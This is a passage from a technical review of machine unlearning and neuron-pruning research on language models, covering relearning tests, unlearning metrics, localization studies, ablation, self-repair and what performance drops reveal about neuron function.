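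The question format also affects the result. With an optimised prompt, an unlearned model scored 53.9% when it only had to choose a letter, but 26.3% when it had to write out the answer. Pal (2025), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, warns that multiple-choice accuracy often overstates how well unlearning has worked. Feng and colleagues recommend that evaluators limit and report how much information a test could add, and test the model in the formats people will use.

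These objections don't explain every recovery. Feng and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which an unlearned model's accuracy on the biology test rose from 29.9% to 62.4%, close to the original model's 64.4%, after training on five examples from the retain set. Five examples can't contain the answers to more than a thousand questions, so most of the knowledge was probably still in the weights.

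### Retraining on facts that don't give away the others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a relearning test that separates knowledge a model kept after unlearning from knowledge it gained in retraining. They make a model unlearn independent facts, such as the years of historical events, then retrain it on some of these facts and test it on the rest. Learning the year of one event doesn't reveal the year of another, so if the model gets the held-out years right, it must still have had the information.

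They define complete removal using mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. If Y is the answer to a question, θ the trained weights and U(θ) the weights after unlearning, complete removal requires

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949 and the training data had contained that date instead, the weights after unlearning should not be predictably different.

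Deeb and Roger mainly tested Llama 3 8B, retraining on 628 facts and testing on 157. They tried gradient difference, training on wrong answers, and RMU, which disrupts a model's internal activations on the forget set. They measured

Recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after retraining

Both accuracies are for the held-out facts. For facts the model learned in its original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method, as long as unlearning preserved performance on other tasks, so unlearning had hidden most of the information rather than removed it.

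Results differed for randomly generated birthdays, which Deeb and Roger had added to the model by fine-tuning. RMU still had a high recovery rate, but the other two methods had rates below 35%, which is close to what guessing would produce. If the original model scores 80% on questions with four options, a model that guesses has a recovery rate of 31%. Facts that a model has recently learned by fine-tuning may therefore be easier to remove. This matters for the tests of MANU and SIMU on invented people, which also used information added by fine-tuning.

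To check their test, Deeb and Roger also retrained a model that had never seen the birthdays. Its accuracy on the held-out birthdays was at most 31.2%, so learning some birthdays did not reveal the others. They also stored birthdays in the first half of a model's layers, then trained only the second half to hide them. The information was certainly still in the model, and retraining raised accuracy on the hidden birthdays from 35% to 83%.

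A low recovery rate still wouldn't prove that the information was gone. A method might hide each fact in a different part of the model, so recovering some facts wouldn't help with the others. Deeb and Roger point out that the design also doesn't work for coding, because coding can't be divided into independent facts. For example, someone who practises loops in one program will be better at writing them in another.

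A relearning test for coding therefore needs a different baseline. One could train two small models, one on data that includes code and one on data without it, prune the first until it performs as badly on code as the second, and then train both on the same small amount of code. If the pruned model improved much faster, it would probably have kept some of its knowledge. If both improved at the same rate, that would be good evidence for Pochinkov and Schoots's hypothesis.

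### How well the measurements hold up

In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) used a baseline of this kind to compare 12 measures of unlearning, using a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and TOFU, a dataset about invented authors. To test whether a measure is faithful, they applied it to 30 models trained with the target information and 30 trained without it. A faithfulness of 1 means that the measure separates the two groups perfectly, and 0.5 means that it does no better than chance.

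They then checked whether a measure that had judged a model successfully unlearned would still look right after relearning. If the score of a model that never saw the forget set rises by G_retrained during relearning, and the score of the unlearned model rises by G_unlearned, then

R = min(G_retrained / G_unlearned, 1)

If relearning raises the first score by 0.2 and the second by 0.5, R is 0.4. A low value means that models had counted as unlearned by the measure but recovered the information unusually fast. Dorna and colleagues also tested quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely and shouldn't bring back anything that is really gone.

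| Measure | Faithfulness | Relearning | Quantisation | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Exact memorisation | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.43 | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| Probability of a reworded answer | 0.71 | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Membership inference (four attacks) | 0.81–0.93 | 0.40–0.59 | 0.48–0.61 | 0.61–0.71 |

Extraction strength, which measures how little of a text a model needs to see before it can complete the rest exactly, did best overall. Exact memorisation, the share of tokens the model predicts correctly, closely resembles the top-1 accuracy that Pochinkov and Schoots used. It is good at distinguishing models that have the information from models that don't, but much less reliable at predicting whether an unlearned model will relearn quickly. The truth ratio, which compares the probabilities of right and wrong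 answers, is even less reliable at predicting this.

Dorna and colleagues didn't benchmark neuron pruning, and their models had learned all the target information through fine-tuning. The exact scores may therefore not apply to a pruned model that has lost a broad skill.

### Why pruning can't guarantee that data has no influence

Selective pruning fits what Feng and colleagues call heuristic unlearning, which aims to stop a model from producing certain content. The procedure puts no limit on how much the forget set still influences the model.

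Suppose the hospital from the earlier example deletes the neurons most specific to one patient's records. The records also influenced the remaining weights, which pruning doesn't change.

The choice of neurons can reveal something about the records, because the selectivity scores depend on the activations the records produce. If the patient had had a different diagnosis, the hospital might have deleted different neurons. The pruned weights would then still depend on the diagnosis, so the removal would not be complete by Deeb and Roger's definition.

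Membership inference can't guarantee that a pruned ability is gone. Deeb and Roger note that it doesn't measure whether the model knows a particular fact. Two models can also get similar scores from one attack, as the pruned and retrained image classifiers did for rockets, and still differ in many other ways.

Retraining a large language model for comparison is impractical, so researchers rely on indirect measures. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) notes that these measures don't verify whether the internal representations are gone. A developer who needs a guarantee has to plan for deletion before training, for example by splitting the data between several models, as Bourtoule and colleagues did.

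## Whether finding the right neurons improves unlearning

If a score finds the neurons behind an ability, changing those neurons should remove the ability more cleanly than changing others. A 2023 forum post proposed using this idea to test interpretability methods, which try to explain what the parts of a network do. If a method identifies the neurons a model uses for code, one can delete them and apply the usual measures of unlearning: how far performance on code falls, how well the model keeps its other abilities, and how long it takes to relearn code.

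One commenter objected that the standard unlearning tests are too easy, because they remove either a random sample of the training data or a single class. Neither resembles data that someone has deliberately chosen or manipulated, such as mislabelled pictures planted to corrupt a classifier, so a method could pass these tests and still fail on harder cases. The proposal also needs a control to show whether an intervention succeeded because it changed the right neurons or would have worked almost anywhere in the network.

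### Planted and memorised text

*Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?* (Chang, Thomason and Jia, 2023) compared five ways of finding the neurons a model uses to recite a particular text. One is the attribution score for knowledge neurons. Another multiplies activation size by the length of the neuron's column of outgoing weights. A third deletes each neuron in turn and records how much the loss rises.

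The other two, Slimming and Hard Concrete, come from research on pruning and learn which neurons to keep. Slimming multiplies each feed-forward activation by an adjustable mask value m_n, freezes the model's weights, and trains the mask to minimise

L(text; m) + λ Σ |m_n|

The first term keeps the model able to recite the text, while the second pushes the mask values towards zero. The model relies most on the neurons whose values stay high. Hard Concrete uses a different penalty and pushes each value close to either 0 or 1, which better matches keeping or deleting a neuron.

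To test the methods against a known answer, Chang and colleagues took 156 sentences defining things that became well known in 2021, after the models' training data had come out. For each sentence, they trained a separate copy of the model to recite it, changing only the outgoing columns of a small random set of neurons. They counted how many of these neurons each method found.

They also tested the methods on 505 passages that Pythia 6.9B had memorised during its original training. Given the first 32 tokens of a passage, the model could predict at least 90% of the next 48. For each passage, they deleted the 0.5% of neurons that a method ranked highest in every layer except the first, and measured how much accuracy fell on that passage and on the other memorised ones. The table gives the results for this model. In the planted test, 0.1% of the neurons had changed and each method could select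 0.1%.

| Method | Planted neurons found (%) | Accuracy lost on the target passage (points) | Accuracy lost on other passages (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 46.4 | 57.7 | 14.7 |
| Slimming | 48.5 | 48.7 | 11.3 |
| Knowledge-neuron attribution | 29.3 | 32.3 | 4.9 |
| Activation times column length | 34.0 | 26.8 | 8.1 |
| Random neurons | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

All the methods did far better than chance, and the two learned masks did best at finding planted neurons and erasing the target. Chang and colleagues think this is because the masks consider many neurons at once. In the smaller models, scoring neurons by deleting them one at a time didn't give the best results, even though it measures each neuron's effect directly. The effects of deleting neurons separately don't reliably predict the effect of deleting them together.

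The masks also did the most damage to other passages, partly because they erased more. When Hard Concrete deleted only 0.1% of the neurons, it lowered scores by 29.2 points on the target passage and 3.8 on the others, close to the result for attribution in the table.

None of the five methods could remove a single passage cleanly. In GPT2-XL, deleting the neurons for one postal address also damaged the model's memory of other addresses, and the same happened among quotations from poems, Shakespeare and the Bible. The methods may have missed neurons specific to each passage, or the model may use the same neurons for related texts. The methods score neurons only on the passage to be forgotten. Scoring them on a retain set as well might have excluded some shared neurons from deletion, but it couldn't separate two passages that depend on exactly the same neurons.

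The memories were also spread through the network. Deleting 0.1% of the neurons in each of 47 layers of GPT2-XL erased more of a passage than deleting the same total number from a single layer. The exception was the first layer, where deletions damaged every passage.

### Tracing a fact and editing it

The original location of a fact may matter less for training than for deletion, because training can give a neuron a new contribution as well as remove an old one. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether locating a fact helps to rewrite it, using 652 facts known to GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters.

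They located the facts by causal tracing. For example, a model might complete "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle" with a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" reduces this to 0.001. Causal tracing then copies the internal vectors at a few neighbouring layers from the original run into the noisy one and measures how much of the probability returns:

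Tracing effect = (p_restored − p_noisy) / (p_original − p_noisy)

If restoring the vectors raises the probability to 0.47, the tracing effect is about 0.5.

Hase and colleagues compared these effects with the success of ROME, an editing method that changes one feed-forward output matrix so that the model gives a chosen false answer. If tracing shows where to edit, ROME should work best on facts with a large tracing effect in the edited layer. The correlation between tracing effect and editing success was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, which ROME normally edits in GPT-J, and close to zero in most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

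ROME achieved an average score of 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, including erasing a fact by lowering the probability of the right answer. In these experiments, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, which left much more for tracing to explain, but tracing never explained more than another 3.2%.

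Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact and some happen to. Since every layer adds to the residual stream, an edit in one layer may override what other layers contribute. Causal tracing would then show where the model carries information about a fact, which may not be the best place to change it.

### Unlearning where the facts were planted

Causal tracing could also have failed because it finds the wrong places. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, removed this uncertainty by planting the facts in known places. They used Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and TOFU's questions about invented authors, with a tenth of the questions as the forget set.

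Lee and colleagues first tested three existing methods for choosing where to unlearn. Each method selected 10% of the outgoing columns in the feed-forward layers, and only those columns could change during unlearning. They plotted forgetting against retention, both measured by extraction strength, and calculated the area under the curve, where a larger area means a better trade-off. Random columns scored higher than the selected ones in both models, with 0.529 against 0.491 to 0.525 in Llama and 0.582 against 0.508 to 0.542 in OLMo.

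To find out whether a perfect choice would have done better, they ran a controlled experiment:

1. Train the whole model on the facts to keep.
2. Choose a random 10% of the outgoing columns and train only those on the facts to forget.
3. Unlearn these facts by changing either the same columns or a different random 10%.

The table shows the area under the curve, averaged over five random choices of columns. The unlearning methods were a weighted form of gradient ascent, NPO (which makes the old answers less likely than they were in the original model), DPO (which trains the model to prefer answers such as "I don't know") and RMU.

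| Unlearning method | Llama: planted columns | Llama: other columns | OLMo: planted columns | OLMo: other columns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | 0.593 | 0.586 | 0.605 | 0.609 |
| NPO | 0.619 | 0.625 | 0.639 | 0.638 |
| DPO | 0.492 | 0.497 | 0.568 | 0.561 |
| RMU | 0.502 | 0.506 | 0.439 | 0.437 |

Knowing the right columns made no clear difference to unlearning. None of the gaps was statistically significant, and the planted columns had the higher score in only four of the eight comparisons. Scores typically varied by 0.01 to 0.03 between random choices, so the experiment could have missed a small advantage but not a large one. A test on invented personal details from LUME gave a similar result, with scores of 0.482 for the planted columns and 0.473 for the others.

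Changing other columns still worked about as well as changing the planted ones when Lee and colleagues trained the feed-forward blocks to reproduce their outputs from step 1, before the model had seen the forget set. They tried this because the unlearning methods train on the model's final output, which may be too indirect for them to benefit from changing the right columns.

They also tested one selection method, WAGLE, on individual weights, and it again did no better than random selection. But this test let 80% of the weights change. Any two selections of that size share at least three quarters of their weights, so the result is weak evidence about whether a small, precise selection would help.

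A more important limitation is that Lee and colleagues measured the models immediately after unlearning. Suppose the planted columns add a vector v to the residual stream whenever the model reads a question about a certain author. Unlearning in those columns can remove v, while unlearning elsewhere can leave v in place and train other columns to add −v, which cancels it. The model would give the same answers in both cases, but in the second it would still store the fact, and further training could recover it by weakening the cancellation. A relearning test on these models would show whether unlearning in the planted columns lasts longer than unlearning elsewhere.

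### The layers that look a fact up

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, did run a relearning test, and the choice of which parts of the model to change made a large difference. They distinguish two stages in recalling a fact. When a model reads an athlete's name, certain feed-forward layers look up the athlete's sport and add it to the vector for the name. Other components then extract the sport from that vector and turn it into an answer. They argue that methods based on the final output, such as causal tracing, tend to pick components in the extraction stage, and that changing these leaves the model other ways to reach the fact.

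To find the lookup layers, they trained simple classifiers called probes to predict an athlete's sport from the model's internal vectors, and chose the layers where the probes' accuracy rose sharply. They then trained Gemma 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B to give a wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes, changing only the selected components. To make the comparison fair, they gave the lookup, tracing and random selections the same number of parameters.

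The edits in the lookup layers carried over much better to multiple-choice questions, a format the training hadn't used. The models' accuracy in giving the new answer was more than 40% higher than with the other selections. Guo and colleagues then retrained the models on the true sports of half the edited athletes and tested them on the rest. This recovered about 20% of the forgotten information after edits in the lookup layers, and up to 63% after edits chosen by causal tracing. Probes also found the original sport with almost 100% accuracy in the early layers of the models edited using causal tracing, so those models still had the information.

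The relearning result comes from only one of their tasks. On a broader set of facts, retraining recovered nothing, whichever components they had edited. When they changed the sport of all the players of one sport at once, such as basketball, the model relearned the original facts easily whichever components they had edited, because these facts aren't independent. Before retraining, most selections of components also did about equally well on this task, with the lookup layers only slightly ahead on multiple-choice questions. Changing a whole category is closer to removing a skill than changing 16 separate facts is, which is a reason for caution about applying the relearning result to code.

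One of their experiments is closer to pruning, because they learned a mask that set some of the weights to zero instead of retraining the selected components. When the number of deleted weights was the same, masks in the lookup layers again gave more robust results. Masks that could cover the whole model, or the components found by tracing, removed a larger share of the extraction components than of the lookup layers. Selective pruning may have the same weakness, because an activation ratio doesn't distinguish lookup from extraction.

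### Fine-tuning modules linked to skills

Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, tested whether location in the model matters for improving a skill. They pruned three related models (Llama 2, its chat version and Vicuna) to estimate how much each module, or component of the architecture, contributed to performance on various multiple-choice datasets. They also recorded which cognitive skills each dataset required. They then used both sets of data to link skills to modules and group modules with similar skills into "communities".

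They then fine-tuned the models on datasets matched to a community, changing either that community's modules, a random set of the same size, or all the modules. Fine-tuning the matching community changed the weights the most, but gave no clear gain in accuracy over fine-tuning random modules. Fine-tuning everything gave the highest accuracy. (One sentence in the discussion describes the models' skills as "more rigidly localized", which contradicts these results and is probably a slip.)

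This is weaker evidence about unlearning than Lee and colleagues' experiment. The communities each mixed several skills and didn't match broad categories such as memory or language, so they may have been poor targets. A model can also learn something new in modules it didn't previously use for the task.

### Why the results differ

Choosing the right neurons is essential for selective pruning, even if it adds little to methods that then train the model. Deleting random neurons in Pythia 6.9B lowered accuracy on a memorised passage by 0.2 points, while deleting well-chosen ones lowered it by up to 57.7. Training random columns in Llama 3.1, however, removed planted facts as well as training the right ones did. As Chang and colleagues point out, deletion gives little freedom to change a model's behaviour, so it can't succeed without finding neurons that matter, whereas training can work around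 the original ones.

Random neurons are an easy baseline to beat because most neurons contribute little to any one text. A score that beats them finds important neurons, but not necessarily neurons specific to one kind of data. A stricter baseline for selective pruning would be neurons that are as active on code as the selected ones but equally active on prose. If deleting the selected neurons preserved much more of the model's general ability for the same drop in performance on code, the improvement would come from the comparison with the retain set.

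The studies also define success differently. Hase and colleagues and Lee and colleagues measured behaviour immediately after changing the model and found that the location of the change hardly mattered. Guo and colleagues found the largest differences between locations when they changed the question format or retrained the model. These results are compatible if training in many places can stop a model from giving an answer, but only changes in a few places remove the underlying information. So far, the evidence that removal depends on location comes mostly from facts about which sports athletes play.

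These unlearning experiments targeted single facts, invented authors or memorised passages, not a skill as broad as coding. Agarwal and colleagues note that most earlier work on unlearning in selected parts of a model used fill-in-the-blank models such as BERT. The experiments also selected parts of different sizes, from single neurons to whole layers. Causal tracing might find the right layer without helping to find the few neurons that matter within it.

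How much a model's abilities overlap may matter as much as where they are. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) varied the model while keeping the data and unlearning algorithms the same. With all three algorithms, models whose internal representations were more separate consistently forgot the target with less damage to everything else. This fits the differences between OPT and Pythia under selective pruning. Shared neurons limit how well unlearning can work, even with a perfect map of which neurons each ability uses.

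Testing such maps is difficult because nobody knows where an ordinary model stores what it has learned. *LACUNA* (2026) points out that using one attribution method to define the right answer would be circular, since the test would measure only whether other methods agree with it. It instead chooses which individual weights in its test models will store the target knowledge before training them on that data. *LACUNA* also criticises an earlier method of planting knowledge for training only the selected neurons on the new information without balancing this against general language modelling. Planted facts may therefore be easier to find or remove than knowledge a model picks up in ordinary training.

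## What a drop in performance shows about a neuron's function

Pochinkov and Schoots conclude from their experiments that some transformer neurons are specialised. Applied to code, the argument has three steps:

1. The selected neurons are more active on code than on other text.
2. Removing them harms performance on code more than performance on other text.
3. Therefore, their function is to process code.

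The conclusion can mean two things. In the weak sense, this model depends on these neurons more for predicting code than for predicting other text. The second step almost establishes this, except that any damage caused by the zeros themselves, rather than by the missing information, has to be ruled out. In the strong sense, the conclusion describes what the neurons compute, for example whether they keep track of open brackets or recognise a sorting algorithm. Someone who wants to know which skills a pruned model has lost needs the strong sense, which is much harder to establish.

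### Selectivity and importance

A neuron can respond to code without contributing much to the model's predictions of code. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested how well a unit's selectivity predicts the damage from removing it. They used image classifiers and measured selectivity by comparing a unit's average activation on its favourite class with its average on all the others:

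selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

The selectivity equals (r − 1)/(r + 1), where r is the ratio μ_max / μ_rest. A ratio of 9 gives a selectivity of 0.8, and a higher ratio always gives a higher selectivity. So for any one class, ranking units by this formula gives the same order as ranking them by the plain ratio used in selective pruning, as long as activations are never negative.

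Morcos and colleagues set each unit to zero and recorded how much the network's loss changed. In a network that reads handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the increase in loss was 0.095, on a scale from −1 to 1. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, it was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less. Most of this negative correlation came from the early layers, and there was no correlation in later layers. They concluded that studying highly selective units may be a misleading way to understand a network.

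Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that the damage had been averaged over too many classes. They removed a unit that responds to beds from a network that recognises 365 kinds of scene. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. A loss of 23 points on one class out of 365 lowers the average by only 0.06 points, so it is easy to miss in an overall score. More than half of the units in the network's last convolutional layer caused a drop of over 10 points on at least one class when removed.

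With 365 classes, the largest drop will sometimes be large by chance. Zhou and colleagues therefore rotated the layer's coordinates at random, removed one of the new directions, and rotated the rest back. This did less damage to individual classes than removing real units. They also used a unit's selectivity for every class to predict which class its removal would harm most. The predictions were right for 38% of the units in networks not used to fit the predictor, compared with about 0.3% for guessing. Selectivity is therefore a useful clue to what a unit does, although the predictions based on it were wrong for most units.

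Selective pruning measures performance on code and general text separately, which is the kind of comparison Zhou and colleagues recommend. The results of Morcos and colleagues are a reason to check the second step by deleting neurons, as Pochinkov and Schoots did. They are also evidence against treating a list of selective neurons as a list of the neurons that matter.

The neurons that are most active on a class, most selective for it and most damaging to remove can also be different neurons. Meyes, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2020), in *Under the Hood of Neural Networks*, mapped the neurons of three small image classifiers by all three measures. In the classifier trained on pictures of clothes, the neurons most selective for trousers were not necessarily the most active on a picture of trousers, and the neurons whose removal did the most damage formed a third pattern. Removing some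 neurons improved accuracy on another class. An earlier study, *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019), found that some units mattered for most classes, some only for particular classes, and some not at all.

Meyes and colleagues add that removing a single unit doesn't show whether it is important by itself or belongs to an important path through the network. Removing a neuron that passes on a signal from elsewhere can hurt performance as much as removing the neuron that computes the signal.

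### Redundancy and Shapley values

Suppose a model's performance on code is max(a, b), where a and b are the activations of two neurons and both equal 1. Setting either activation to zero leaves performance at 1, but setting both to zero reduces it to 0. Someone who tested each neuron separately would conclude that neither had anything to do with code. Someone who removed a and then b, without restoring a, would conclude that only b mattered, or that only a mattered if they removed b first.

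Suppose instead that performance is min(a, b). Removing either neuron reduces it to 0, so each appears responsible for the whole ability.

Shapley values, which come from the mathematics of sharing a payoff among people who cooperate, treat the two neurons equally in both cases. A neuron's Shapley value is the average amount it adds over all the orders in which one could switch the neurons on. With two neurons, there are only two orders. If v(S) is performance with only the neurons in S switched on, then

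Shapley value of a = ½ [v({a}) − v(∅)] + ½ [v({a, b}) − v({b})]

For max(a, b), this is ½ (1 − 0) + ½ (1 − 1) = ½. For min(a, b), it is ½ (0 − 0) + ½ (1 − 0) = ½. Each neuron gets half the credit in both cases, which is fair, but the value no longer shows whether the neurons can replace each other or need each other. Calculating it also takes a lot of computation, since the number of sets doubles with every extra neuron. For a language model, we would have to estimate it from a sample of orders or treat groups of neurons as single units.

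Trained networks contain redundancy, but it can be hard to distinguish from other explanations for a change in performance. When Meyes and colleagues removed half the units in a layer of their digit classifier, accuracy fell most for the digit 7 and least for the digit 3, even though the two digits were equally easy to separate in the original pictures. They suggest that the network may have used more of its capacity for 7 or stored 3 more redundantly.

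Dropout may encourage redundancy. Morcos and colleagues point out that a network can withstand dropout by copying the information in one unit to several others, and that it needs only enough copies to withstand the share of units dropped in training. When they trained networks with dropout rates of 10%, 20% or 30%, training accuracy fell very little until they removed about that share of the units. OPT was trained with 10% dropout, so deleting a few of its neurons might do little damage even if the model used all of them for code.

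Selective pruning handles redundancy better than removing one neuron at a time, because it can remove all the redundant neurons at once. Redundancy is more likely to hide a neuron's real function than to make an unimportant neuron look essential. It therefore casts more doubt on concluding from a small drop that neurons have nothing to do with code than on concluding from a large drop that they matter for it.

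### Self-repair

In the max(a, b) example, both neurons are always on. A network can also have a backup that becomes active only after another part fails. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, observed this in a 7-billion-parameter language model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave it unfinished factual sentences, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played, and measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output raises the score of the predicted token. The total effect is how much that score falls when the layer is ablated and later layers can respond.

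For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although it should be at least as large because later layers also lose an input they may need. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more to the answer, and some later feed-forward layers lowered the answer's score less than before. This self-repair was only partial. The model had been trained without dropout, so networks can develop self-repair without being trained with parts missing.

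Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied single attention heads on ordinary text, including a million tokens of the Pile for a Pythia model with a billion parameters. They define

self-repair = change in the right token's score − change in the head's direct effect

For example, if a head contributes 0.5 to the score and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed some self-repair, but the amount varied widely between tokens. Sometimes the model overcorrected, and ablating the head raised the score.

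Possibly 30% of the repair came from layer normalisation, which doesn't involve any backup component. Removing a head usually makes the residual stream shorter, so normalisation divides it by a smaller number and everything that remains becomes larger. If S is the divisor before ablation and S′ the divisor afterwards, a head in the last layer changes the score by

Δscore = (S/S′ − 1) × original score + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

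Suppose the original score is 10, the head contributes 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. The change is 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31, so a 2% change in scale offsets more than a third of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda tested one head in a smaller Pythia model on the tokens where it mattered most. The divisor shrank on 91% of those tokens when they replaced the head's output with activations from other text, and on all of them when they replaced it with zeros, as selective pruning does.

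Backup components are hard to find before they are needed. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tests this on the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, in which three heads copy a name to the end of a sentence and eight others are known backups for them. Ranking the heads by the damage from ablating each one in the intact model places a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head only 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Ranking them by how much that damage grows once the three main heads are removed raises the figure to 94%.

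Rescoring the neurons after each round of pruning can reveal backup neurons that become more active, but it would miss repair through layer normalisation, which can happen without any neurons becoming more active.

Self-repair usually makes drops smaller, but it can create a false difference between two kinds of text if it repairs one more than the other. Suppose a neuron adds 0.5 to the correct token's score in both code and prose, and later layers make up for 0.4 of the loss in prose but only 0.1 in code. Deleting the neuron then lowers the score by 0.1 in prose and 0.4 in code, so the neuron looks four times as important for code. Comparing the result with random deletions helps, because if code generally gets less repair, random deletions should also lower the score more in code.

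A neuron's activity is also hard to link to its function because some components push against the right answer. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) cites a finding by Oskin that, across 18 models, the contributions opposing the predicted token were typically about seven times as large as those supporting it. A neuron could therefore be highly active on code because it suppresses certain predictions. Deleting it might still harm the model, but it would be wrong to describe it as a neuron "for" those predictions.

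### Neurons that serve several features

In superposition, one neuron helps to represent several unrelated features. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 on loops, which make up 20% of the tokens in code, and on French, which makes up 1% of the tokens in general text, and an activation of zero on everything else. Its mean absolute activation is 0.6 on code and 0.03 on general text, so its ratio is 20 and selective pruning would remove it early. If accuracy on French then fell by 30 percentage points, accuracy on the whole retain set would fall by only 0.3 percentage points. Both steps of the argument would hold, even though the neuron also helps to represent French.

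The ratio gives some protection against this. If half the retain set were in French, the neuron's ratio would drop to 0.4 and the neuron would not be pruned. The danger comes from features that are rare or missing in the retain set.

Results from Zhou and colleagues may count against the suggestion that dropout makes neurons more specific to a task. They trained two versions of the same image network, randomly dropping half the units of one layer in only one version. In that version, removing a single unit from the layer reduced performance on any one class much less, and far fewer of the layer's units matched a recognisable visual concept. Redundancy could explain the smaller reduction, since other units might take over, but it doesn't easily explain why fewer units matched a concept.

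This comes close to the direct test that the language-model results lack, and it makes dropout a less likely reason for the difference between OPT and Pythia. It isn't decisive, because 50% dropout on the units of an image network may work differently from 10% dropout in a transformer. Units in the layer before also became more important to single classes, which may have compensated for the dropout.

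### Code, its format and its common tokens

The forget set is a sample of text that stands in for the ability to program. A model might do badly on it because it lost its knowledge of indentation and brackets, or because it lost its understanding of algorithms. Pochinkov and Schoots partly address this with Skip50, a measure that skips the 50 most common tokens, but it doesn't separate knowledge of format from understanding of algorithms.

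For the Python data, the skipped tokens include "import" and "def", which are part of the language's grammar. Many of the remaining tokens are variable names, which a model can often copy from a few lines earlier without understanding the program.

"License" is also on the list, presumably because so many files on GitHub open with a copyright notice, which is written in legal English. Pochinkov and Schoots used at most 1,000 tokens of each file, so if they kept the beginning of each one, the notices could make up a good part of the sample. Some of the neurons selected for code might then help the model reproduce licences.

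The exam results in *Modularity in Transformers* are a rough test of whether pruning for code removes knowledge about computing. After this pruning, Mistral kept 93% of its score on college computer science, 92% on high-school computer science and 94% on machine learning. After pruning for biomedical papers, it kept 65% of its score on professional medicine, although both prunings stopped at a similar loss on their target text. Pruning for code therefore seems to have removed less of the related exam knowledge than pruning for biomedical papers did.

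One explanation is that the neurons selected for code mostly handle its form. Another is that computer science exams test theory in plain English, and a model may have learned that theory mainly from textbooks. The scores are also noisy. The formal logic score fell to 80% after pruning for one collection of GitHub code and to 92% after pruning for another, although the two collections contain much the same kind of text.

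A better test would vary subject and format separately. It would ask the pruned model about programming in ordinary sentences, and have it continue a shopping list written with the brackets and quotation marks of a data file. If the model answered the questions but failed at the list, it would mainly have lost the format. If it continued the list but couldn't explain what a loop does, it would have lost knowledge of programming.

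### Dissociations in damaged brains and networks

Neuropsychologists have long faced the same problem when they infer a brain region's function from the abilities a patient has lost. They call it a single dissociation when damage impairs one ability and spares another. Pruning that harms a model's performance on code but spares its performance on prose is an example.

Damage can impair one task more than another (a single dissociation) without any specialisation, because one task may be more fragile. Suppose two tasks use the same machinery, but one needs ten steps to go right and the other needs two. If damage to that machinery makes each step fail 10% of the time, the first task succeeds 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of the time and the second 0.9², or 81%.

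Meyes and colleagues checked whether the classes that were hardest for their networks also lost the most accuracy after ablation. The correlations in the three networks were 0.60, 0.48 and 0.26. With only ten classes in each network, none was statistically significant, so the pattern could be real or due to chance.

A double dissociation, in which one kind of damage mainly harms the first task and another mainly harms the second, is stronger evidence. If code were simply more fragile than other text, all damage should hurt code more. Mistral shows a clear double dissociation between code and biomedical papers. The table shows the percentage of the intact model's accuracy that remained.

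| Pruned for | Accuracy on code | Accuracy on PubMed Central |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 78 | 94 |
| PubMed Central | 96 | 79 |

Fragility can't explain this pattern. The pattern is absent for code and StackExchange, because pruning for StackExchange reduced performance on both to about the same level (76% and 77%).

Even a double dissociation doesn't prove that a network has separate modules. David Plaut demonstrated this in 1995 with a small neural network that pronounced written words by way of their meanings. It used the same parts for concrete words, such as "table", and abstract words, such as "truth". Yet some lesions harmed its performance more on abstract words, and others harmed it more on concrete words, because the two kinds of word relied on those parts to different degrees. Concrete words had richer meanings in the network and relied more on the connections that refine a rough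 first guess at a word's meaning. Selective pruning could produce the table above in the same way, by finding neurons that all subjects use to different degrees.

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording simulated the chip from an early Atari games console and removed its transistors one at a time, checking each time whether the chip could still start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Some transistors were necessary for only one of the games. Each of these was a switch in a circuit that does something basic, such as adding two numbers, and only that game needed the operation in its opening moments. Calling one a "Donkey Kong transistor" would therefore misdescribe its function.

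The comparison works well for code. A neuron that helps the model match brackets would be much more necessary for code than for prose, but its function would be matching brackets, so an essay full of nested parentheses might need it too.

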